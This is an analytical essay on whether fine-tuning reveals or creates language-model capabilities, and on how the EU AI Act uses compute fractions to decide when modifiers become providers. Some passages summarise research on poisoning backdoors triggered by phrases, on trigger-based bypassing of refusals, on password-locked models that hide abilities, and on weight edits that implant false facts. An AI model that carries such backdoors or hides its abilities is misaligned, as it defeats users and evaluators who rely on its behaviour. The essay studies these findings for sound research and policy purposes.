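Davidson and colleagues' compute estimate for InstructGPT is too low. They based it on the number of tokens, but OpenAI's own figures, given earlier, add up to about 1.8% of pretraining compute, roughly six times as much. The 3,900-fold gain comes from multiplying two results. Supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying them assumes that gains combine without diminishing, which Davidson and colleagues doubt, and they call the result overly optimistic. The gain was also measured by how often human judges preferred a response, which is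 what the reinforcement learning had optimised.

The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on the assumption of compute-optimal training. The original estimate used PaLM, and Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, too few for the 540-billion-parameter model. That model was therefore worse than it should have been for its compute, which made it easier to match. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, which they expected to be less undertrained. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight datasets. Part of the drop may be because the new tasks involved less mathematics.

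Step-by-step reasoning improved the score on the eighth dataset, a set of algebra problems called Aqua, but the CEG came out as 0.05, as if the technique were equivalent to removing 95% of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues call this figure meaningless. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model had done worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a better score corresponded to less compute.

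The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also changes with scale. Toolformer models with 124 million and 355 million parameters gained almost nothing from most of the tools, and the benefit appeared only at around 775 million. If an enhancement helps large models more than small ones, the extra training compute needed to match it differs from the training compute it would save.

### What a large gain at a tiny cost shows

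A latent ability would explain how a fine-tuning run can gain so much from so little compute, but so would well-chosen data. General pretraining is an inefficient way to teach a narrow skill because most of the text is irrelevant to it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is relevant. A fine-tuning run that uses 0.1% of the pretraining compute, and only relevant text, contains ten times as many relevant tokens as all of pretraining. To reach the same total with general text, the developer would have to pretrain on eleven times as much. If the skill depended only on the number of relevant tokens processed, and the model's size stayed the same, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would be 11. The run would have taught the skill in the ordinary sense, with no need for a latent ability, though real learning is less simple than this example.

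Both explanations therefore predict large gains from little compute. Cases where we already know the answer confirm that neither a small compute ratio nor a large CEG distinguishes them. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought leave the weights unchanged, so the weights could already support whatever the model does with these methods, apart from anything the prompt itself supplies. Their CEGs range from barely above 1 to more than 67, with the highest for chain of thought on a toy task of joining the final letters of words. By contrast, Yang's run taught Llama 3 8B the contents of little-known stories, at a compute ratio of 0.3% or less. General web text might never mention what happens in those stories. If so, no amount of it would produce the same improvement, and the CEG would have no upper limit.

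The verifier combines the two. It can only choose among solutions written by the original model, so the ability to solve any problem it gets right was already latent in that model, which found the answer within 100 attempts. The ability to recognise a correct solution may not have been latent, because OpenAI fine-tuned the verifier on 100 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, marked right or wrong.

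The CEG can't be calculated when models without the enhancement are unable to do the task at any scale. Step 3 is to find how much pretraining would bring such a model up to p\*, and if no amount would, C′ does not exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the programs that turn a language model into an agent. The measure therefore can't describe the clearest case of creation, in which an ability is completely absent before fine-tuning and present afterwards.

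An undefined CEG doesn't prove that a capability was created, either. One example is a system that uses GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and operate laboratory hardware. A language model alone can't synthesize anything because it has no laboratory, and connecting it to one doesn't change its weights.

### Minerva as a test case

Minerva is the hardest entry in the table to classify. Davidson and colleagues' survey lists it as an enhancement, alongside prompts and tool use. Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained password-locked models to hide abilities, cite it as an example of very large fine-tuning runs that teach models new capabilities. They don't give an argument for this or say how large a run has to be.

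In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training three sizes of PaLM to predict text, as in pretraining. About 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, which had not been in PaLM's pretraining data, made up 95% of the new data. Ordinary cleaning tends to strip formulas out of web pages, but the team took care to keep them intact.

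The table shows the further training each model received, the compute ratio assuming PaLM was pretrained on 780 billion tokens, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Further tokens | Compute ratio | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 164 billion | 21% | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| 62B | 109 billion | 14% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| 540B | 26 billion | 3.3% | 8.8% | 33.6% |

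Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10% for the extra training compute comes from the largest model. They compared how long its chips were in use during pretraining and the extra training, which doesn't measure how many operations the chips performed. Their gain of more than 67 comes from the smallest model, which scored 14.1% on MATH, compared with 8.8% for the unmodified 540B model. The smallest model's extra training used about 21% as much compute as its pretraining, roughly twice the figure they list beside the gain. That was about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, six times the compute used to pretrain the 760-million-parameter GPT-3, so the argument that the extra training was comparatively small has little force here.

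Even so, the extra training helped far more than the same amount of general pretraining would have. Going from PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B multiplied compute by about 67 and added 7.3 points on MATH. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 21% more compute adds about a third of a point, but Minerva's 21% added 12.6 points. Extending that line gives a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1,700, and taking a majority vote among many of the model's answers raises the estimate to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

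Someone who thinks fine-tuning taught the model the capability can easily explain the difference, because the technical text was new to the model. PaLM 540B was much larger than PaLM 8B, but Google had trained both on the same number of tokens of general text, so comparing them shows the effect of more parameters rather than more mathematical training.

Lewkowycz and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether PaLM could already do much of the mathematics and only needed to learn the notation, as a supporter of elicitation might argue, since it had rarely seen intact formulas. They fine-tuned PaLM 8B directly on the MATH training problems, which come with worked solutions in the right notation, for up to 3,000 steps. If each step processed 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, this took at most 0.1% of the pretraining compute. The score rose only from 1.5% to 5.6%, even though the team chose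 the best version by its test score. Minerva 8B reached 14.1% with only four solved examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning it on the same training problems brought no improvement.

A short run with the right format and the right kind of problem recovered about a third of Minerva's improvement. Some of PaLM's mathematical ability was probably latent, and the rest seems to have needed the long run. The experiment isn't conclusive, because a short run can fail to bring out an existing ability, and PaLM overfitted the small training set. But it is better evidence that Minerva's training taught it something than the size of the run or the gain. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain Minerva's improvement. The team searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that Minerva had solved with high confidence and found none of them, and changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems made no consistent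 difference to its accuracy.

The verdict may differ between skills within the same run. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, the largest model improved only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while its score on MATH almost quadrupled. It also gained more points on MATH than the smallest model, with less than a sixth of the smallest model's ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute. The model with more pretraining compute made better use of whatever the technical text added.

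A more direct test would count how many MATH problems PaLM solves at least once in many attempts before the extra training. Minerva 62B solved 84.5% of them at least once in 256 attempts, or somewhat more than 68% after the team allowed for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. If PaLM 62B comes close to that with the same number of attempts, it had most of the ability before the extra training, which mainly made the ability reliable.

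### Estimates from thousands of models

Davidson and colleagues had only a handful of models per benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others, covering 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that only the best 2% of fine-tuned models exceed, and treat that score as the performance developers can attain with current methods. They do not calculate a CEG.

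This attainable score rises with pretraining compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 83% on IFEval (which tests instruction following), 54% on the hardest level of MATH, and 56% on MMLU-Pro (which mostly tests knowledge). Among models that have only been pretrained, one with more compute often scores below one with less. This is a problem for step 3 of the CEG, which requires a single amount of compute at which an unenhanced model reaches a given score.

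Pretrained models are already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. This fits the older results for Minerva, whose estimated CEG was 1,700 on MATH but only about 5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the knowledge test that preceded MMLU-Pro. At the scale developers normally use, fine-tuning seems to add little knowledge but improve mathematical performance a lot.

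For four of the six benchmarks, the curve barely moved from one period to the next. This is consistent with reading the curve as a measure of latent capability, where pretraining sets a limit and fine-tuning brings the model up to it. But in mathematics the curve kept rising, mostly among models with the most pretraining compute. In a separate estimate by model size, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

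A rising limit could mean that developers got better at revealing what their models could already do, or that they began teaching the models more. It could also mean that the base models had improved, since a recent 13-billion-parameter model may have had far more and better pretraining text than an old one. Zhang and colleagues' compute axis doesn't help separate these explanations, because it counts only the pretraining of the base model. A model that went through a long reinforcement learning run, or learned from a stronger model's answers, appears at the same point on the axis as one that did neither. The attainable score rises with pretraining compute, but this could be because more pretraining leaves more abilities to reveal or because it makes a model quicker to learn new ones.

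## The case that little compute can create a capability

The compute ratio is low whether a well-pretrained model already has an ability or learns it quickly during fine-tuning. Critics of the ratio think people underrate quick learning. Their simplest evidence is cases where a model certainly lacked something and then acquired it with almost no compute.

### New facts and triggers

A false statement makes a good test, because pretraining text will rarely have asserted it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wrote thousands of false statements into language models, one at a time. They treated a weight matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table. One vector (the key, k) identifies a subject, such as the physicist Pierre Curie, and another (the value) encodes what the model recalls about that subject. To make a model treat Curie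 as a medical researcher, they calculated his key, searched for a value that made "medicine" the likely answer, and changed the matrix from W to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top.$$

The vector Λ depends on the difference between the new value and what the old matrix returns. C summarises the keys of ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other stored facts small.

Meng and colleagues tested 2,000 such edits on GPT-J, the model behind Toolformer. Before the edits, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 16% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. The edits left most facts about similar subjects unchanged. After the Curie edit, the smaller GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, a detail that was not in the edit.

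Most of the compute for an edit is used to search for the value. If the search took 100 steps over 50 texts of 30 tokens each (round numbers for illustration), the 6ND formula gives 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than 0.0001% of GPT-J's pretraining compute. This excludes calculating C, which is done only once. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also installed the false facts, but it made the model wrong about most similar subjects too.

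Backdoors are another example. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 doctored documents mixed into the pretraining text were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models produced gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more doctored documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

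Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of doctored examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The obvious reply is that a fact or a trigger is not a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues informally describe a capability as covering a representative set of inputs, most of which no training set will contain. An edit changes only one association, in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from its reverse, so changing both takes two edits. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

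Backdoors add even less capability. An untrained network already produces gibberish, and a model that refuses harmful requests can often answer them. The doctored text only added a new condition under which the model does these things. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that more complex behaviours may not follow the same pattern, and notes that earlier researchers found them harder to plant.

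*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) provides some experimental support for the reply. In its experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of those capabilities that made them look different. When the team fine-tuned a model further on a task that needed a wrapped capability, the model began using it again within a few training steps. A backdoor looks a lot like a wrapper. But critics of the ratio are interested in the exceptions, which these results don't rule out.

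The counterexamples defeat the simplest version of the criterion, which treats a low compute ratio as enough to show that the model already had the capability. They don't defeat the argument that compares fine-tuning with learning from scratch, because it applies only when fine-tuning takes far less compute. Teaching an untrained network to link one phrase to one response should take very little compute, so fine-tuning is unlikely to take much less.

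Facts and capabilities are also hard to separate. A model that programs well but has never seen the documentation for a particular software library can't use that library. A few pages of documentation might let it write many programs it couldn't write before.

Rules fall somewhere between facts and skills. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain how a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a dataset. Suppose a model can apply any of 1,024 ciphers and assigns each the same probability of being the one in use. An example that fits only one cipher removes 10 bits of uncertainty and lets the model decode every message, which is a general behaviour acquired from one example. But the model could already apply the cipher, and those 10 bits would not have taught it how.

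### The growing denominator

Another objection is that the ratio depends on how much irrelevant text a model was pretrained on. Suppose 300 million tokens of fine-tuning are enough to teach a certain skill, and a developer fine-tunes two models of the same size on them. One was pretrained on 300 billion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, and neither pretraining run covered the skill. Fine-tuning has to teach both models the same thing, but its compute ratio is 0.1% for the first and 0.002% for the second. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the skill would count as created in the first model and revealed in the second.

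A fixed cut-off therefore becomes more generous as pretraining grows. At 0.01%, further training on fewer than 30 million tokens counts as revealing a capability if the model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. If it was pretrained on 15 trillion, the limit is 1.5 billion. Yang's run on 265 little-known articles and stories processed about 910 million tokens of synthetic text. That is about 0.3% of 300 billion tokens but only 0.006% of 15 trillion, so a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would count as having known the stories before the run.

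The poisoning study includes a real example of the same effect. Souly and colleagues also trained 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which changes the pretraining compute (the denominator) but not the size of the model. In the 600-million-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 doctored documents, regardless of how much text the models were trained on.

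In a separate experiment, models needed more doctored text to learn the behaviour when that text was packed densely into each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive weight updates on such text first. A model can therefore learn different amounts from two runs with the same number of tokens, and so the same compute ratio.

Supporters of the ratio can answer that the model trained on 15 trillion tokens is much less likely to lack the skill in the first place. More text covers more subjects, and developers usually train larger models on more text. There is some evidence that size helps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier experiments on models of the same size with different random starting weights. On many tasks, each model either succeeded reliably or failed entirely,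 and larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper's own experiments, on models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, link the sudden appearance of a skill during training to the model learning an attention pattern that the task requires. This support is only indirect, because these models are very small and the comparison is between model sizes rather than amounts of text.

The same finding also creates a problem for using the ratio as a test. Two models with the same size and amount of training text have the same pretraining compute. Suppose one does a task well, the other fails at it, and the same fine-tuning run leaves both able to do it. The ratio is the same for both, but the run gave the second model a capability the first already had, unless the second also already had it without showing it.

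The answer also works only for skills that general text covers. More pretraining doesn't help with private documents, events after developers collected the text, or subjects they filtered out. Even where it does help, a low ratio can come from brief fine-tuning or from extensive pretraining, which are different kinds of evidence. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens after pretraining on 300 billion gives the same ratio as fine-tuning on 1.5 billion after pretraining on 15 trillion. There is no reason to expect the much shorter fine-tuning in the first case to offset the much broader pretraining in the second.

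### How prior knowledge affects the speed of learning

Theorists have begun to calculate how much training a new ability needs when a model has already learned related things. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a case where the ability is absent by construction. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and a "teacher" network labels it with

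$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} \max(0,\; x \cdot w_j^*).$$

Each vector w\*ⱼ is a feature, a direction in the input that the teacher responds to. A student network of the same form starts with the first m features exactly right, as if it had learned them in pretraining. Its last unit is very small and points in a random direction. Fine-tuning has to turn that unit towards the missing feature.

Boursier and Flammarion let the output layer adjust much faster than the hidden layer. This makes smaller units turn faster, so the unused unit turns quickly while the pretrained ones barely do. They prove that, with high probability, the student learns the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to d, however many features it has already learned. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

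In this model, a little fine-tuning therefore creates something new. Learning the new feature takes roughly 1/m as many examples as learning the whole task, so a student that already knows 1,000 features could learn one more with about 0.1% of the data. The comparative-compute argument is right that pretraining supplied most of what the task requires, but the student lacked the last feature until fine-tuning.

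It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The network has only two layers and one new feature to learn, the features are all at right angles to one another, and d must be at least on the order of m². In Boursier and Flammarion's simulations, full fine-tuning, which updates every layer at the same rate, distorted the old features, and the student did worse on new data.

The theorem also limits the amount of data rather than compute. Learning begins with a slow phase whose length grows in proportion to m. A student with more features doesn't need more examples, but it may need to train on them for longer.

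Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, study learning speed in a simplified version of reinforcement learning. Each attempt consists of T yes-or-no decisions and normally earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability p, the chance of a reward is p^T. With eight decisions, that chance is 0.4% for a model that guesses, 17% when p is 0.8 and 43% when p is 0.9. The model learns only from rewarded attempts, so a weak model wastes most of its compute.

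In one version, the task combines several skills that the model has already learned to some degree. Patel and colleagues varied the model's proficiency at each skill and measured how long fine-tuning took to reach 99% of the best possible performance. The time fell exponentially as prior proficiency rose, so each equal improvement in proficiency divided the training time by the same factor. The curve has no break to mark where fine-tuning stops creating a capability and starts revealing one.

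This result partly helps supporters of the ratio. If training time depends so regularly on prior proficiency, we could estimate a model's prior proficiency from its training time. But we would also need to know how long a model with no proficiency takes to learn the same task, and the ratio uses pretraining compute instead.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified. Its components are single-layer networks, and the inputs within an attempt are independent of one another. They checked one prediction on a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, using school-level mathematics problems. Versions that had some supervised fine-tuning beforehand improved faster in reinforcement learning, while the version without it earned almost no reward at first. This result supports their explanation of why rare rewards slow learning, but it doesn't test the exponential relationship.

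The two theories also differ on whether fine-tuning can go beyond what pretraining supplied. In Patel and colleagues' main model, fine-tuning cannot change the input representation learned in pretraining, so pretraining limits the accuracy that fine-tuning can reach. Quadrupling a large pretraining dataset roughly halves the error that fine-tuning cannot remove. In Boursier and Flammarion's model, fine-tuning can change the representation and add the missing feature. Yang's claim that pretraining sets a ceiling would be true of the first model and false of the second. Each result follows from an assumption about which weights can change, so neither theory settles the question for language models.

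Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 passes on 800 terms and their codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of about 19,000 abnormalities seen in patients. The code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and called a fact latent if at least one answer was right. They then recorded when the model's most likely answer became correct. The share of correct codes rose from 2.8% to 71.9%.

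| Correct answers among 50 samples before fine-tuning | Average passes needed to learn the code | Fastest rate of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 9.7% of codes per pass |
| At least one | 2.9 | 21.1% |
| At least one, but under 10% | 3.4 | 20.5% |
| 10% or more | 1.0 | 27.8% |

One chart shows that the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others by the last pass, but the paper's discussion gives 100% and 60%. The average learning times imply that about 7% of the facts were latent, and at that share only the chart's figures are consistent with the overall 71.9%.

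All 800 facts were part of the same fine-tuning run, so they share one compute ratio. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi worded the prompt for each fact in five ways, so each pass covered 4,000 examples. If each example had about 50 tokens, the 20 passes processed 4 million tokens, or about 0.0013% of the tokens in even a 300-billion-token pretraining run.

 

Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the pretraining compute taught the model both the facts it half knew and about 500 others it had shown no sign of knowing. The others took about four times as long to learn, which is a small difference given that the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute varies by a factor of thousands across published runs.

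The study covers one model, one training configuration and one kind of arbitrary fact, so its result may not apply to skills. Fifty wrong answers also don't prove that a fact is absent. A model that gives the right code 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never giving it in 50 samples.

### A continuum or a line

Both the exponential relationship and the graded learning speeds suggest a continuum from ignorance to mastery, with fine-tuning moving a model some distance along it. On this view, any boundary between revealing and creating a capability is partly a choice. If Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had drawn 500 samples per term instead of 50, some facts they classified as "not latent" would probably have counted as "latent", with no change in the model's weights.

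Another experiment in the same study suggests a sharper difference. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for the functions of genes. They then tested it on 379 other terms whose codes it had originally got wrong and which were not in the training data. It gave the right code for 22. The improvement was concentrated among the 40 or so terms that had shown latent knowledge, and negligible among the rest. Training on other codes could bring out a code the model half knew, but the model could learn an unknown code only if it was in the training data.

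We can ask whether the training data had to supply the missing information when the capability is knowing a fact. The question is harder to answer for skills, because a good lesson in long division should help a student with problems the lesson doesn't contain, whether or not the student already knew how to do long division.

Donoway and colleagues also resist a pure continuum. Their measure, excess description length, is

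$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L\right),$$

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. If a model starts out 3 bits worse per answer than it ends up, and closes the gap steadily over 20 examples, its EDL is about 30 bits. The measure itself is a matter of degree. But Donoway and colleagues hold that learning scales with data in qualitatively different ways when fine-tuning elicits a capability and when it teaches one. Their paper supports this with definitions, proofs and toy models, and leaves the measurements to a companion paper.

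If they are right, how a model improves during fine-tuning is more informative than the total compute used. Two runs can use the same number of FLOP while one model improves sharply after a few examples and the other improves slowly throughout. Developers can record the improvement during any fine-tuning run with almost no extra compute.

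## Compute fractions in law and in developers' safety policies

Lawmakers and AI developers use fractions of training compute as cut-offs for deciding who must document a modified model or how much effort to put into testing one. They have to make these decisions without waiting for researchers to settle whether fine-tuning revealed the model's abilities or created them.

### The European Union's one-third rule

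The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, such models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a test for this.

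A downstream modifier, meaning someone who modifies a model that another provider made, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the potential for large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in that class.) Judging whether a change is significant could take a lot of work, so the Commission offers an indicative sign:

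$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Many companies keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a minimum in its place. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly ten times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The 10²³ figure is from the Commission's indicative criterion for calling a model general-purpose, which also requires that the model generate language, or images or video from text.

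A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model will usually face a stricter test. Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it crosses the threshold, while the limit for a company that doesn't is a tenth of that. The two companies could therefore carry out identical runs on the same model, and only the one without the figure would count as a provider.

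The legal outcome also depends on who does the training. If the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the extra training takes. An outside company could therefore become a new provider through a run with a compute ratio of 50%, while the same run by the original developer would change nothing. This distinction makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the original developer already has the duties, but not for testing whether the model has gained an ability.

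The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment, so a modifier that uses less than a third of the original compute could still count as a provider. The Commission is blunter in its published answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

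### Duties and enforcement

Under the Act's preamble, the obligations of a modifier who becomes a provider "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". The European Commission applies this limit to the four documents the modifier has to produce. The technical documentation for regulators and the information for companies that build on the model need to cover only the modification. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content need to cover only the data used for it. A modifier based outside the EU may also have to appoint a representative there.

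The modifier has more obligations if the original model carried systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects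 to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, according to the publication page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates look like errors rather than signs of a revision, because the 10²³ FLOP criterion that Mayer Brown describes is the one in the 2025 text.

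### Why the threshold became a fraction

In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* of April 2025, the AI Office initially proposed a fixed amount of compute. It planned to call a model general-purpose at 10²² FLOP, and anyone modifying a model would have become a provider at a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. The threshold for the extra duties that come with systemic risk was a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

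Between April and July, the Commission raised the general-purpose criterion tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, and made the modification threshold relative to the original model's compute. It raised the criterion because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The guidelines don't discuss the abandoned version of the modification threshold, but they do explain the use of a fraction. Training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed compute threshold is stricter for people who modify large models.

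By the 6ND estimate, someone fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters under the April draft could have used about 560 billion tokens before reaching 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the limit would have been 5.6 billion tokens. Under the one-third rule, the limit for ordinary fine-tuning is a third of the original number of training tokens, whatever the model's size.

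The Commission says it aims to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters, and defining the threshold as a fraction achieves that. But the threshold still rises with how long the original model was trained, so the growing-denominator problem now has legal consequences. If two models are the same size but one was pretrained on a trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion, a modifier reaches the threshold after training the first on about 330 billion tokens or the second on five trillion.

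The table applies both versions of the threshold to runs from earlier sections. It is only an illustration, since the Act didn't exist when most of these runs took place, and OpenAI and Google were fine-tuning their own models.

| Run | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute ratio | Above one third? | Above 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0012% or less | No | No |
| Yang's run on 265 little-known texts | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3% or less | No | No |
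| InstructGPT, both stages | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8% | No | Yes |
| Minerva 8B | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 21% | No | Yes |
| Minerva 62B | 4.1 × 10²² | 14% | No | Yes |

Neither threshold separates revealing a capability from creating one. The s1 run, which is the favorite example of elicitation's supporters, and Yang's run, which plainly taught the model something, fall far below both thresholds. The Minerva runs, which probably did teach the models some mathematics, would have exceeded the April threshold, but so would InstructGPT, which is usually considered an example of elicitation.

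No run in the table comes near a third. The Commission expected this, writing in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time and calling the rule primarily forward-looking. If the compute that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, a third would cost about $17 million. Few outside companies would spend that much on somebody else's model, though some now do, and Cursor's Composer models exceed one third.

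The ratio can be imprecise near the threshold because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. If a modifier reports a ratio of exactly one third, and both underlying figures could be off by that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62%. The rules on what companies must count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data, can shift the ratio further.

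The April draft also contained a second test, which the final guidelines' section on modifiers leaves out. If the original model was below the 10²⁵ FLOP line for systemic risk and the modification brought the total above it, the modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties. For example, a company that added 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ would have crossed the line with a compute ratio of about 11%. The reasoning was that nobody would have assessed such a model's systemic risks, since the original provider had no duty to. Under the final rule, a ratio of 11% doesn't by itself suggest that the modifier is a provider.

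### Measuring the change directly

If the legal question is whether a model has changed significantly, a regulator could test the model before and after the modification. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study of how to do this, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of measuring a change in behaviour and then ask whether compute could be used as a proxy for them.

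One way is to compare capability profiles. An evaluator estimates how difficult a task each model can handle in each of several broad cognitive domains, which gives a list of levels for the original model and another for the modified one. The distance between the lists is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \right|,$$

where C with the subscript o,i is the original model's level in domain i, and C with the subscript a,i is the altered model's. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, because it counts changes in every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up.

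The sum does not distinguish a large gain in one domain from small gains in several, which matters to anyone worried about dangerous abilities. Suppose a model starts at level 3 in each of four domains. Raising all four to 3.5 gives a distance of 2, and so does raising only one to 5. The largest single difference would be 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. A regulator who fears a jump in one ability might therefore prefer the largest single difference, which Pacchiardi and colleagues reject, though even that would miss an ability too narrow to change the level of a whole domain.

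The other way is to compare the two models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA, which other researchers introduced for comparing pairs of models on multiple-choice tests:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more often than two unrelated models would.

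Say a model answers 50% of four-option questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, including all those it got right before. It gives the same wrong answers to the 30% it gets wrong both times, so the two versions agree on 80% of questions. Chance agreement is 40% (0.5 × 0.7 for right answers plus 0.5 × 0.3 × ⅓ for wrong ones), so κ is 0.67. If the fine-tuned model had instead chosen its wrong answers at random, the versions would agree on 60% of questions and κ would be 0.33. Accuracy rises by 20 points in both cases, but fine-tuning changes much more of the model's behaviour in the second.

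Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. They acknowledge that this choice is normative. If a model improved at only a few specific tasks, its capability profile would hardly change, whereas a question-by-question comparison could detect the improvement if the evaluator picked the right test. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a change on either measure makes a new model.

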